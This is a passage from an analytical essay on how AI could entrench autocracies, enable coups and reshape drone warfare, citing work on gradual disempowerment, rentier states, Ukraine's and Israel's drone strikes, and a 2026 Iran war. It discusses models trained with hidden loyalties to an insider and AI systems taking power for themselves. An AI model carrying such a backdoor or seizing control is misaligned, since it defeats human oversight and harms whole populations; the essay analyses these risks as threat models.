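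Chinese surveillance also relies on people. The Diplomat's *The Sentinel State* (2024) attributes its strength to the combination of technology and a disciplined party organization, and argues that other regimes can't get the same results by importing the equipment. A party member or a Basij volunteer can report whom the neighbors listen to and who has started holding meetings at home, which a street camera would miss. But volunteers can also protect a cousin or denounce a rival, and their biased reports will become part of the software's data.

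## What changes when rulers need fewer soldiers, officials and taxpayers

Iran's government survived January 2026 because enough armed men obeyed when it ordered them to shoot. It also needed technicians to cut off the internet, jailers and judges to deal with tens of thousands of arrests, and money to pay them all. Every dictator relies on people like these, and they can refuse, quit or change sides. If AI does their work, a ruler becomes harder to remove even if surveillance never gets much better at predicting who will rebel.

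Dictators face threats from both the masses they rule over and the elites they rule with, according to the political scientist Svolik (2012). For a long time the elites were the bigger danger. Andrea Kendall-Taylor and Erica Frantz, who studied how autocrats have left power since 1948, found that coups caused as many as half of all ousters in the 1960s and 1970s. The Dish's *It's A Revolutionary Era After All* (2014) quotes their finding that this share had since fallen below 10 percent. In SBS's *Strongmen have reason to fear the street*, Kendall-Taylor and Frantz report that the share of ousters caused by revolt rose from 4 percent to 12 percent after the Cold War, and reached a quarter in 2010–2012, during the Arab Spring.

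A dictatorship often survives the removal of its dictator. Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2014), in *New Data Set*, distinguish three outcomes when an autocrat loses power: elected leaders take over, someone from the ruling group succeeds him and the regime continues, or a different group sets up its own autocracy. AI that protects a dictator from a coup may therefore do nothing to help his regime survive his death.

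### Six ways autocracies end

Revolts work mostly by making a country ungovernable. Strikers stop the trains and refineries, and crowds fill more streets than the police can clear. AI could weaken both tactics by doing the strikers' work and by helping police find organizers, though it is much better at identifying people after a protest than before one. Strikes will keep some force as long as people drive trucks and repair power lines. Software will probably replace office workers before robots replace electricians, so the ability to halt a country may pass to a smaller group of workers before it disappears.

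Revolts often succeed because soldiers refuse orders. In Romania in December 1989, troops fired on protesters for several days, then the army changed sides and Nicolae Ceaușescu's government fell. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, argues that autocracies can be only as repressive as the people who carry out their orders will tolerate. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes another limit, that a government can't do too much harm to the part of the population its soldiers and police come from. An army of drones and robots would remove both limits.

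People would still have to maintain the machines. If a regime replaced 500,000 soldiers and police officers with drones maintained by 5,000 technicians, it could screen, watch and pay this smaller group far more easily. But each technician would matter as much as a hundred soldiers did, and one could ground the whole force with a bad software update. Mutiny would become less likely but more damaging, at least until robots could also repair and supply one another.

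Elites can defect too, but AI surveillance could work better on them than on the public, because false positives are much less of a problem in a small group. If five of 500 senior officials are plotting a coup, a test that is 99 percent accurate will flag about five plotters and five innocent officials. Many dictators would be willing to dismiss all ten. A ruler with AI administrators also needs fewer ministers and generals. But whoever controls the AI systems joins the elite and can defect as well.

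Succession has weakened regimes that neither protests nor coups could bring down. *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, a guide from the careers organization 80,000 Hours, notes that the Soviet Union collapsed a few years after Mikhail Gorbachev came to power. The guide suggests that a dictator could direct an AI system to keep pursuing his goals after his death and give it control of the army and the surveillance network. But he would have to hand over real power while he was alive or trust his heirs to do so later, and they would have strong reasons to change the system's instructions. Making the instructions impossible to change would also prevent him from correcting his own mistakes.

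Dictatorships also fall when they can no longer pay their supporters. Until now a rich economy has needed educated people with some freedom to think and work, so rulers who crushed such people usually slowed growth. AI could do the research and run the factories without that freedom, but it needs enormous amounts of electricity and advanced chips. A dictator who imports his chips depends on foreign suppliers instead of his own engineers. Amodei calls chips and chipmaking tools the greatest bottleneck to powerful AI, and judges that China is several years behind the United States in producing the best chips in quantity.

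That makes foreign pressure the hardest of these routes to close from inside a country. Nazi Germany, Mussolini's Italy, imperial Japan and Cambodia's Khmer Rouge all fell because other countries defeated them. AI would end this threat only for a state that got far ahead of every rival.

### A small group seizes power suddenly

Even a small group of coup plotters usually needs many people to cooperate, including officers to move troops, police to stay in their barracks and officials to keep working the next morning. Each of these people tries to guess what the others will do, because joining a failed coup can be fatal. If AI systems did most of this work, the plotters would have far fewer people to persuade, and the systems would carry out orders without waiting until one side was winning.

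*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report for the research organization Forethought, describes three ways AI could make it easier to seize power. A head of government could openly build AI systems that obey only him, and use them to replace officials who might have objected. Someone at an AI company could train a secret loyalty into a model, which would behave normally until that person needed its help. Or a small group could have exclusive access to AI that is much better than everyone else's at planning, hacking and designing weapons.

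An AI model with a secret loyalty could enter an army through ordinary purchasing. An insider at the company that trains the model could tamper with the training to give it a hidden instruction to serve the insider. The army might then buy the model to run its drones and logistics because it is the best one available. Every copy would carry the same instruction. The insider would not need to recruit any officers, and the army's background checks on its own staff would not detect the tampering.

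*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) lists others who might attempt something similar. A leader already in office could carry out a "self-coup". Foreign hackers could take over an automated army, which would be worse than destroying it because they could then use it. A leading AI company could build a new force from scratch if AI let it expand its factories quickly enough. This last scenario is the least plausible, because drone factories are large and the existing army would probably notice them.

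Nobody has attempted a coup like this, so the argument rests on what past coups required. The danger grows as AI controls more of a country's armed forces. If AI controlled a tenth of the drones and people controlled everything else, a hidden loyalty in the AI might cause a disaster, but it wouldn't be enough to take over the country. Governments might not notice when a takeover becomes possible, because each purchase would look like a sensible upgrade.

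### Citizens lose their leverage gradually

People could also lose control of their government without a coup or even a plot. *Gradual Disempowerment* starts from the claim that states serve their people largely because they depend on them. In this view, states build schools because they need workers and taxpayers, and extend political rights because they need soldiers. Elections matter too, but Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence may matter more.

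In one scenario, AI makes governments less dependent on their citizens in three ways. If AI produces most of the wealth, governments will get most of their taxes from AI companies and have less reason to keep people educated and productive. If AI handles most policing and defense, governments will have less to fear from protests or disobedient troops. And if AI drafts and interprets the laws, they may become so complex that citizens can't challenge them without an AI of their own. Elections could continue throughout, with politicians still voting on bills that AI systems had proposed, written and explained to them.

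This outcome can come about without anyone wanting it. A finance ministry may adopt AI because it makes fewer mistakes than clerks, and an army may adopt it because a rival army has.

Drago and Laine (2025) make the economic part of the argument more bluntly in *The Intelligence Curse*. They argue that a preference for human workers won't protect jobs such as teaching, because parents may well want human teachers but the state will have lost its financial reason to fund schools. They also suggest tracking the share of government revenue that comes from corporate taxes, which averaged 11.5 percent in 2022 across the OECD, a club of mostly rich democracies. If governments begin to depend mainly on taxes on AI companies, as some already depend on oil, that is a sign that their citizens' leverage is shrinking.

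Kulveit and colleagues warn that taxing AI companies to give everyone an income would only shift the problem. Citizens who live on government payments have no economic leverage over the state, which can threaten to stop the payments. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) proposes a tax on the use of AI and urges governments to pass it soon, while they still have a reason to care. Acting early makes sense, but a future government could repeal the tax or keep the money.

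Both versions of the argument treat leverage as mainly economic, which is a weakness. Retired people produce little and pay less tax than workers, yet democratic governments look after them well, because they vote and because most workers have parents and expect to grow old themselves. Drago and Laine accept that culture and institutions change slowly, but think incentives eventually outweigh both. The example of pensioners can't settle the question, because they live among workers whom the state still needs, and no modern country has governed a population in which almost nobody works.

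### What oil states show

The nearest thing to a test is the rentier state, a country whose government gets most of its income from a resource such as oil instead of from taxes on its people's work. About 90 percent of oil states were authoritarian between 2000 and 2021, compared with roughly 70 percent of poor countries and about half of all countries, according to Stanford FSI's *Resource Concentration and Authoritarianism*. Oil may not have caused all of this, since some of these countries were autocracies before they produced oil.

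Oil-rich autocrats can treat their citizens very differently. Drago and Laine quote Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog's comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which each earned slightly more than $8,000 per person from natural resources in 1995–2014. Both were desperately poor in the 1970s, and each then had one ruler for decades. In Oman, public services grew quickly, and child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, the president's circle kept the money, and infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109. *Token Taxes* is therefore wrong to include Oman among countries where most citizens live in abject poverty.

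Eibl and Hertog attribute the difference to rulers' fear of being overthrown. Where revolt was a credible threat, as in Oman, the ruler bought people off with welfare. AI wealth may therefore not make dictators generous, because the technology that makes a ruler rich could also remove the threat that would push him to share. Drago and Laine add that a ruler who gives in once can return to repression later.

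Norway has remained democratic even though it gets about 30 percent of its state revenue from oil and its oil fund holds more than $300,000 per citizen. It had been a stable democracy with an honest civil service for decades before it found oil. Research that Drago and Laine cite suggests that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. If AI revenue has similar effects, the quality of a country's institutions when the money arrives would matter more than the amount.

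The comparison with oil holds only partly. The Belfer Center, a research center at Harvard, describes rents as income that comes from abroad, takes little work to produce and goes mainly to the government. But companies sell AI at home as well as abroad, and in most countries the profits go to them first. A government that owned the data centers would resemble an oil monarchy much more than one that had to tax private firms. Where companies keep most of the money, people may have more to fear from the companies than from the state.

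Oil also can't do people's jobs, so oil states still need people to run their ministries and fight their wars, which they often do badly. Plithides (2025), in *Why Energy-Dependent States Lose Wars*, describes how Saudi Arabia mobilized 150,000 troops and 170 strike aircraft in 2015 against about 30,000 Houthi fighters in Yemen, who had no air force. The Houthis now effectively govern the north of the country. An oil state that neglects its people may therefore fight poorly, but one with a capable robot army might not. Drago and Laine also point out that oil runs out, giving its owners a reason to develop the rest of the economy, whereas AI keeps improving. On balance, these differences make AI look more dangerous than oil, if it does replace soldiers and officials as well as earn money.

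### Amodei's four tools

Amodei's essay is the best-known recent account of how AI could strengthen autocracy. It assumes that AI will soon amount to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", which Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports he expects within a year or two. He worries most about four uses of such a system:

- Autonomous weapons: millions or even billions of armed drones could defeat foreign armies and follow every citizen at home.
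- Surveillance: AI could break into computers everywhere, read all electronic communication and list everyone who disagrees with the government, including people who have never said so openly.
- Propaganda: a personal AI that knows someone for years could gradually shape all of that person's opinions.
- Strategy: a "virtual Bismarck", named after the statesman who unified Germany, could advise a ruler on diplomacy, war and the economy, and on how to use the other tools.

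Together these guard against most of the ways autocracies end. Drones carry out orders that soldiers might refuse, surveillance finds plotters, propaganda leaves fewer people wanting to revolt, and good advice prevents the blunders that bankrupt a regime or start an unwinnable war. The evidence for these uses of AI is uneven. Governments already use AI surveillance, but as Amodei says himself, the drones in Ukraine were not yet fully autonomous. He extrapolates the power of AI propaganda from people who have fallen in love with chatbots or become delusional while using them. Those cases fall far short of showing that AI could persuade most of a country to accept a level of repression it would otherwise fight.

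He considers the Chinese Communist Party the most dangerous potential user, because it combines strong AI with an autocratic government and an existing surveillance system. He ranks democracies with advanced AI next. Laws and customs normally stop them from turning their armies and spy agencies on their own people, but these safeguards work partly because such an operation requires many participants, and a few people can operate AI tools. He then lists undemocratic countries that host large data centers, which they could seize, followed by AI companies, including his own.

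Amodei has a commercial interest in some of his conclusions. He wants the United States to stop selling advanced chips to China and to supply AI to democratic armies. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* reports that some critics accuse Anthropic of stoking fear to limit competition, while others point to its $200 million contract with the Pentagon. His commercial interest is a reason to examine his policy advice closely, but it doesn't make the four tools less plausible.

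### Could a dictatorship last forever?

A totalitarian regime is an autocracy that demands complete submission from everyone, usually in the name of an official ideology. None has lasted much longer than a lifetime. The Nazis ruled Germany for 12 years, and the Kim family has ruled North Korea for nearly 80. The economist Bryan Caplan argued in 2008 that a future one might last far longer. According to 80,000 Hours, he estimated a 5 percent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and then last at least another thousand. Such a government would be especially hard to escape because it would have no rivals to defeat it. One of Caplan's main concerns was that fear of other catastrophes, such as pandemics or dangerous AI, would persuade governments to accept mass surveillance and other policies that a totalitarian movement could later use.

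Caplan saw succession as the central weakness of totalitarian regimes, since every leader eventually dies and the next one may believe something else. He discussed technologies that could overcome it, such as life extension and genetic screening for loyalty. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe how a regime could do so with AI, by saving a perfectly loyal model and repeatedly replacing its AI workforce with copies of it, so that loyalty never fades. Constitutions and scriptures have helped institutions survive for centuries because people can copy them exactly, but people still have to interpret them, whereas a copied AI would keep the original's interpretation. The same technology could let governments make treaties that machines enforce indefinitely, even after both sides regret signing. Regimes or parents might also learn to alter people's preferences so that those people never want to change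 their minds.

These mechanisms explain how a regime could last once it had taken over, but not how likely it is to take over. 80,000 Hours puts the chance of stable totalitarianism below 1 percent over roughly the next century. Caplan's figure of 5 percent over a thousand years, if spread evenly, is also below 1 percent per century, at about half a percent. Both are educated guesses, and they measure different things, because Caplan's covers only a world government, while 80,000 Hours includes a regime that permanently controls a large part of the world.

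### Why it might not work

A ruler who replaces people with AI has to trust the AI. A reader commenting on *AI-enabled coups* argues that attempting such a coup makes it very easy for AI systems with goals of their own to take power instead. The plotter has to rely on the AI systems to seize the country and then hand it over, and can't easily use people to control them at the same time. Dictators traditionally protect themselves by having rival services spy on one another. This works poorly with copies of one model, because they all share any flaw or hidden instruction.

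If a regime keeps copying the same model without changing it, the model will also fall behind foreign AI and become easier to hack as attackers learn its weaknesses. The regime can update it, but during each update someone could tamper with the model or its goals could shift. A world government could perhaps get by with an outdated model, but a regime with strong rivals couldn't. These problems make it much harder to keep one set of goals in place for centuries, but the regime's subjects would be no freer if a hacker or the AI itself took control.

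Foreign rivals may not free a repressed population. Amodei imagines a world like George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, in which several powers with equally good AI can't defeat one another and each represses its own people. Competition can even make things worse for citizens. Drago and Laine cite research by McInnes and colleagues on how weapons have shaped societies. Bronze was scarce, so only a small elite of chariot warriors could have bronze weapons, and power was concentrated among them. Iron was plentiful enough to equip large armies of ordinary men, so power spread more widely. States had to organize themselves in whatever way won wars. If automated armies win wars, a country that spends heavily on citizens it doesn't need could lose to one that spends less on them.

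The remaining objection is that people will resist. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticizes *Gradual Disempowerment* for treating citizens as onlookers. The Luddites smashed the power looms that threatened English textile workers in 1811–1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. The people AI displaces now are often highly skilled professionals, who may be better at organizing, and Hollywood's writers have already gone on strike for rules on AI. Jedlička expects a movement against AI to face a bloc of "AI-loyalists" whose jobs and fortunes depend on the technology. He also expects countries to differ. Europe's welfare states might reduce the harm to displaced workers, for example, while China's government could control the pace of automation and what people hear about it.

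A long decline with no resistance is unlikely. But the Luddites lost, as did most machine-breakers, even though they faced human soldiers rather than machines. Resistance has the best chance while the state still needs the people who are resisting, and that may not be when they are angriest. In a simplified model by Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise at first as AI spreads, then collapse shortly before machines can do everything. If that is right, most people will have little reason to revolt during the years when a strike would hurt most. The state would still need some people for a time after wages collapse, but nobody knows whether that would last months or decades.

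## Whether AI weapons favor large states or small groups

Whether AI weapons strengthen or weaken large states depends mostly on the offense-defense balance, the cost of a successful attack compared with the cost of defense. A ruler with an obedient robot army is safe only as long as nobody else can build weapons that beat it. Rebels, criminals and small neighboring countries can use AI too, and they don't have to conquer a state to make it ungovernable.

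If a drone costs $1,000 and the missile that shoots it down costs $10,000, an attacker who spends $1 million on drones forces the defender to spend $10 million. A government with a thousand times the attacker's budget can keep this up for a long time. In a contest of spending alone, a cheap weapon lets a small group outlast a state only if the ratio of defense cost to attack cost is larger than the ratio of the state's budget to the group's.

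The attacker usually also chooses where to strike. If a country has 500 power stations and the attacker can send 20 drones at any one of them, the government needs 20 missiles at every station. Those 10,000 missiles would cost $100 million, to stop an attack that costs $20,000. The government can avoid most of this expense if it finds the attackers before they launch, so cheap weapons give states a strong motive to watch their people.

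### The argument that weapons decide who rules

An old argument holds that the dominant weapon of an age shapes its politics. Weapons that few people can afford, such as those made from scarce bronze, favor elites, while weapons that many people can use, such as those made from plentiful iron, favor broad participation. *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman* makes a similar argument about later Europe, where autocracies could supply heavily trained, armored horsemen more easily than democracies could. Gunpowder then made large numbers of men valuable again, and knights could no longer reliably put down peasant revolts.

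Readers of that essay disputed the history. One pointed out that longbows, pikes and guns had ended the dominance of mounted knights by about 1500, long before most of Europe became democratic. Two others disagreed about whether Athens owed its democracy to an elite of heavy infantry or to the middle- and lower-class rowers who powered its warships. If the theory can explain the same democracy by either an elite force or a popular one, it isn't precise enough to predict much. Weapons are probably one of several influences on politics.

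Autonomous drones also fit the theory badly. Rifles are cheap, but each needs a person to carry it, so a government that arms a million riflemen has to keep a million armed people reasonably content. Drones could be cheap and still need very few people to operate them. They might therefore help small groups fight governments without giving ordinary citizens any more power.

The essay's readers also disagreed about what weapons can achieve. Some argued that drones can destroy things but can't make a hostile population accept a government, which still takes police, riflemen and legitimacy. Others replied that attackers in recent wars often wanted only to wreck the other side's ability to fight. The difference between destroying and governing matters a great deal for a small group, because blacking out a city may bring down its government without putting the group in charge.

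### Two drone attacks in June 2025

The best evidence that cheap drones can hurt a great power comes from Ukraine. On June 1, 2025, its security service attacked four air bases deep inside Russia, one of them in Siberia, more than 4,000 kilometers away. *How Ukraine's Operation “Spider's Web” Redefines Asymmetric Warfare*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, describes how Ukrainian agents smuggled about 150 small drones into Russia and hid them in wooden cabins on cargo trucks. Russian drivers, who didn't know what they were carrying, parked near the bases. The cabin roofs then opened by remote control, and 117 drones took off so close to their targets that Russian air defenses had no time to react.

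Each drone cost $600 to $1,000, so the whole swarm cost at most about $117,000. Ukraine said it hit 41 aircraft and caused about $7 billion in damage. The Insider's *Caught in the “Spiderweb”* (2025) gives 12 to 14 bombers out of service, at least temporarily, as the most credible figure. That was up to 15 percent of Russia's fleet of such aircraft and about a fifth of those ready for combat. Even on the lower count, the damage was worth thousands of times what the drones cost.

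The attack didn't reduce the bombing of Ukraine, though. Russia fired about 90 missiles and drones a day in January 2025 and about 140 a day in August. The attack did make Russia's bombers much more expensive to use. Commanders moved many of them to the Far East, and a mission that had taken four or five hours now took about 23. The Insider notes that the aircraft are old and Russia can't easily replace them.

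AI played a smaller part in the drone attack than many accounts suggest. Pilots in Ukraine steered the drones over Russia's own mobile phone network, while free autopilot software kept them steady when the signal lagged. Ukrainian planners had studied old Soviet bombers in museums and may have used pictures of them to train software that guided the final dive. CSIS thinks this is likely, but nobody has publicly confirmed it.

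Israel used a similar trick on June 13. Its intelligence agency, Mossad, had reportedly spent months smuggling drone parts into Iran in suitcases, trucks and shipping containers, according to FDD's *Israel's Mossad Smuggled Drone Parts Ahead of ‘Operation Rising Lion’* (2025). The drones were launched from inside Iran and struck radars and communications. Minutes later, more than 200 Israeli aircraft attacked over 100 nuclear and military targets, as CSIS's *Ungentlemanly Robots* recounts. Iran first responded with only about 100 drones, compared with the more than 200 drones and missiles it fired at Israel in April 2024.

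Capable states ran both the Ukrainian and the Israeli operations, so neither shows that a small group could do the same. The drones were cheap compared with the rest of each operation. Ukraine spent about 18 months on planning, ran agents inside an enemy country and got all of them out before the attack. Israel had an air force ready to fly through the gap in air defenses. A terrorist group might have knocked out a few radars, but it would have had no aircraft to send in afterward.

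AI could narrow this difference by doing some of the planning. A capable model could study satellite pictures of a base, adapt the autopilot software and work out a delivery schedule. It would help less with finding accomplices who won't talk to the police. But Ukraine needed few trusted people inside Russia, because the drivers thought they were delivering ordinary cargo.

### Ungoverned zones around a hardened core

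*A Shakeup Is Coming for the Nation-State*, a spring 2026 essay in The New Atlantis, bases a forecast on these two attacks. Large countries have long relied on distance for protection, as Russia did against Napoleon. But distance no longer protects a base in Siberia if a truck driver can unknowingly deliver a precision strike to it. In the essay's forecast, governments that can't protect people from such attacks will lose those people's loyalty, and some regions will become gray zones where the state exists in name only.

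The essay suggests that two kinds of successor might take over. One is a company backed by a major power, like the Hudson's Bay Company, which governed large parts of North America for the British Empire. The other is "entrepreneurial warlords" with drones and local support. The essay considers Yemen and parts of Pakistan, among other places, vulnerable.

In this forecast, the strongest states don't collapse. The precedent is the Catholic Church, which lost its monopoly in Europe after the printing press arrived but became more centralized and better organized in response. Similarly, states in Europe, North America, Russia and parts of East Asia could use AI to harden their borders, scan communications and stop threats early. Within this smaller core of surviving states, constitutional democracy could turn into a technological police state. The forecast therefore includes surveillance states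 in some parts of the world and fragmentation in others, each partly a response to the same weapons.

The essay presents this as a thought experiment and says that perhaps none of it will happen. Its main weakness is that it generalizes from Ukraine and Israel, which have two of the world's most experienced militaries, to rebels and warlords. The claim that hardened states could keep order is also uncertain, because the trucks got through in Russia despite its large security service and strict controls.

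In *Defence Dominance* (2021), T.X. Hammes, a researcher at the US National Defense University, makes the narrower and stronger argument that cheap weapons help small states defend themselves. Commercial satellites can photograph objects as small as 50 centimeters, and radar satellites work at night and through clouds, so a small country can buy much of the information that once required its own space program. It can also launch long-range drones from ordinary shipping containers, which an invader would struggle to find. Hammes estimates that a factory with 100 modern 3D printers could produce 10,000 simple drones a day, each able to fly 50 kilometers.

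Printing a drone's body is easier than obtaining the motors, batteries and explosives it needs. The labels "offense" and "defense" can also be confusing. A drone that is good at destroying trucks and ships is an offensive weapon in a single fight, but it can make a small country harder to invade. Cheap strike weapons could therefore protect more small states from conquest while also leaving more places that no government can control.

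### Why AI could favor the superpowers

Drones need information about what to attack, and large states have far more of it. Carnegie AI Safety's newsletter article *LLM-Powered Drones Could Reverse the "Democratization of Warfare"* acknowledges that cheap AI has helped weaker armies so far. Ukraine's TFL-1 module, for example, costs $150 to $620. Once the operator marks a target on a screen, the drone flies the last stretch alone, even if Russian jamming cuts the connection.

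According to the article, the next step will probably favor the United States and China. Drones with onboard language models could plan and carry out whole missions, and one person could direct a swarm in ordinary language. A small country could afford the models, but not the satellites, aircraft and spies needed to locate the enemy. Maven, an American system that combines military data, had 179 live feeds in 2024. If such data went directly to drones already circling over enemy territory, the time from spotting a target to hitting it could fall from hours to minutes.

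This forecast concerns weapons that no army has yet used on a large scale. It is most convincing for targets that move, such as missile launchers and commanders, because a week-old photograph is useless for finding them. A refinery or an air base does not move, so an attacker can study it for months using commercial images, public documents and information from people who have worked there.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, offer a broader reason to expect concentration. If AI agents can do skilled work, a country's power will depend on how capable its AI is and how many AI chips it has. A state far ahead of the rest might develop military technology that nobody else can match, such as a cyberweapon that destroys an enemy's infrastructure all at once, or sensors that reveal hidden nuclear submarines. A country with such technology would have little to fear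 from cheap drones.

Hendrycks and colleagues also warn that AI could help small groups of terrorists design biological weapons or hack critical infrastructure. They want governments to track advanced chips much as they track uranium. Both fears can be justified at once, because winning a war takes enormous resources, while a pathogen that spreads by itself could let a few people do terrible harm without a large budget or an advantage in chips.

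### Maven and the Minab school

The U.S.-Israeli war with Iran, which began on February 28, 2026, is the largest test of these arguments so far. It set the world's best-equipped military, using AI to choose targets, against a poorer country with thousands of cheap drones and missiles.

AI made the American attack very fast. Maven, built by Palantir, combines satellite images, drone video, radar and intercepted signals, then suggests targets and the weapons to use. According to Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026), Maven used Anthropic's model Claude to rank targets and draft legal justifications for strikes. Work on target lists that used to take staff hours took several minutes. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Iran War Has Cost $25 Billion So Far, Pentagon Says* puts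 the total at over 13,000 in six weeks, or about 300 a day.

One of the first day's targets was an elementary school in the southern town of Minab, where two Tomahawk missiles killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) explains what went wrong, based on interviews with officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation. The school stood on land that had belonged to a military compound, and the main intelligence database still listed it as a base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. By 2017, walls separated it from the base and a playground was visible from space. An analyst noticed changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that wasn't connected to the main database.

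People disagree about how much to blame AI. Officials describing the investigation cited a series of failures, including a rushed schedule and too much reliance on Maven, which some staff expected to flag outdated information. Palantir says that it isn't responsible for the data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Former military officials cited by Military Times blame humans, not AI. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* adds that no public reporting shows that AI decided by itself to attack the school.

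These accounts conflict less than they seem to. The database error was human and years old, but AI helped planners get through more than a thousand targets so quickly that nobody caught it. The Pentagon had also cut most of the staff who check for risks to civilians, and the team at the command running the war had shrunk from ten people to one. Nobody from these teams reviewed the site. Officials don't know whether a review would have saved the school, and the Pentagon hasn't released its report.

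Minab also weakens the argument that data give superpowers a decisive advantage. The United States had the best sensors in the world, yet it failed to identify a school that anyone could have found in commercial satellite pictures or on the school's own website. Collecting information isn't enough if the right piece never reaches the people choosing targets. Even so, a large state can make terrible errors with AI and still win battles. The children of Minab and their families suffered for this mistake, but it hardly slowed the campaign.

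### What Iran's cheap weapons achieved

Iran couldn't stop these attacks, but it could strike its neighbors in response. Between February 28 and the ceasefire of April 8, the United Arab Emirates alone faced 2,256 drones and 563 missiles, according to Long War Journal's *Iran's war against regional states* (2026). Defenders shot down most of what Iran launched. One undetected drone killed six American soldiers at a command post in Kuwait on March 1, according to CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike*.

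Shooting down drones was expensive. An Iranian Shahed drone costs an estimated $20,000 to $50,000 and a Patriot interceptor about $4 million, according to El Cronista's *A $4 million missile to stop a $35,000 drone*. At $35,000 each, the drones sent against the Emirates would have cost about $79 million, while one Patriot per drone would have cost $9 billion. No country used Patriots that freely. American forces mostly shot at drones with air-to-air missiles costing up to $1 million each. But Gulf states did use hundreds of Patriots, and Bahrain may have used up to 87 percent of its stock by late March.

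Because the United States is so rich, running out of missiles was a bigger problem for it than paying for them. US forces used more than half of their interceptors in less than six weeks, and replacing them could take up to four years, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *A Quick Look at the Cheap Ways to Shoot Down Strike Drones*. RUSI, a British defense institute, concluded from the war's first 16 days that the industrial capacity to replace munitions matters more than dominance on the battlefield. That would give large economies an advantage in a long war, but only if their factories make weapons quickly enough.

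Drones and missiles from Iran and its allies struck at least 84 infrastructure sites in the Gulf at least 135 times, according to a Reuters investigation described in Digi24's *Atacurile de precizie ale Iranului au paralizat infrastructura din Golf*. In every case that Reuters examined, the damaged equipment was among the most important at the site. Some of it was only a few meters across or hidden under a roof. Iran clearly knew a great deal about its fixed targets, even though it had nothing like the American network of sensors.

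The strikes hit at least four of the eight power stations connected to desalination plants in Kuwait, which gets 90 percent of its drinking water from desalination, according to TVN24's *Skala zniszczeń w Zatoce Perskiej była ukrywana*. Attacks on Amazon data centers in the Emirates and Bahrain caused disruption that lasted at least six months. In June, Reuters reported that the Emirates had released at least $3 billion of frozen Iranian money in return for an end to attacks on their infrastructure. The Emirates denied both the deal and the payment, while a senior Iranian official confirmed the payment but denied that it was connected to the attacks. If the Reuters report is right, Iran gained far more money from its cheap weapons than it spent on them.

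They didn't win the war. The ceasefire collapsed in July, and in early December a US naval blockade was still in place. By November 11 it had blocked more than $30 billion worth of Iranian crude oil exports, according to the US military, and it has since turned back more ships. Iran has made the Strait of Hormuz dangerous, and Ya Libnan's *Iran claims more tankers hitting sea mines in Hormuz* (2026) reports several claims in one week of tankers striking mines. The National's *The US will remain central to Gulf and Arab security* (2026) distinguishes the ability to punish an enemy from the ability to shield cities and ports from retaliation. The United States was very good at punishing Iran but much less good at shielding cities and ports.

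Iran is also a large country with its own missile industry, so its success shows what a medium-sized state can do but doesn't show that a gang could do the same. The Houthis in Yemen are closer to the small groups in these arguments. In early December they launched a cruise missile toward Riyadh, which air defenses intercepted, and they claimed an attack that killed four senior Syrian officers in Saudi Arabia. But they have Iran's backing and their own territory, so they too have more resources than an independent militia would.

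### Cheaper defenses

Defenders could switch from $4 million missiles to cheaper weapons. Homeland Security News Wire reports that the Gepard, a German-designed anti-aircraft gun, can destroy a Shahed drone for roughly $300 to $1,000. A shot from Britain's DragonFire laser costs £10, and microwave weapons might disable an entire swarm at once. The United States and India are among the countries racing to build drone interceptors for about $5,000 each, according to Stephen N R's *Iran war's new defence lesson*.

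Interceptors priced at $5,000 each would shift the cost advantage over Shahed drones to the defender. If it took three to stop one $35,000 Shahed, the defender would spend less than half as much as the attacker. Small attack drones are harder to stop affordably, because three interceptors would still cost 15 times as much as one of the $1,000 drones that Ukraine hid in trucks.

Short range is the main limit on these defenses. Lasers and microwaves work over a few kilometers, and lasers also lose power in bad weather. Guns have a much shorter range than missiles. Jamming fails against a drone that finds its way by comparing what its camera sees with stored pictures. These defenses can protect an airport or a palace at a reasonable price, but not a pipeline hundreds of kilometers long. They would therefore push governments to guard a few valuable places well and leave the rest exposed. This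 is roughly the pattern of protected and exposed areas that The New Atlantis predicts, within countries as well as between them.

### How fast AI capability spreads

How long large states can keep an advantage in AI depends on how quickly others catch up. In late 2026, the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by months, and the price of a given level of capability has been falling steeply. A small group can't train a leading model, but it can download one that would have been among the world's best months earlier.

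A lead of some months in AI protects a state only if the state uses that time to fix its weaknesses. Programmers can often fix a software flaw within months, but factories need up to four years to replace the interceptors fired in six weeks of war. In that time, attackers will get several generations of better AI.

Computing power spreads much more slowly than AI models do. *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment* (Bego, 2026), a paper for the London institute Chatham House, finds that the United States and China still have most of the world's computing power, investment and talent in advanced AI. Large American technology companies spent over $300 billion on data centers and other infrastructure in 2025. Bego thinks the field could still open to others, because military budgets are rising, governments want AI they don't have to import, and a fall in the value of AI companies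 could turn attention to cheaper open models. She calls these projections speculative, and they concern countries such as South Korea and Ukraine more than armed groups.

Whether models or compute matter more depends on the task. An attacker who wants to write guidance software for a drone or find one weakness in a water company's network needs a single good result, which a downloaded model on a few rented chips might provide. A state that wants to check every satellite image, guard every network and read every message needs an enormous number of results each day. That requires data centers, which are large, fixed and easy to find. Hendrycks and colleagues expect rival powers to threaten each other's data centers to stop anyone from getting too far ahead. The strikes on Amazon's data centers show that a country with much less AI of its own can already threaten those within reach of its drones.

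### When each side would be right

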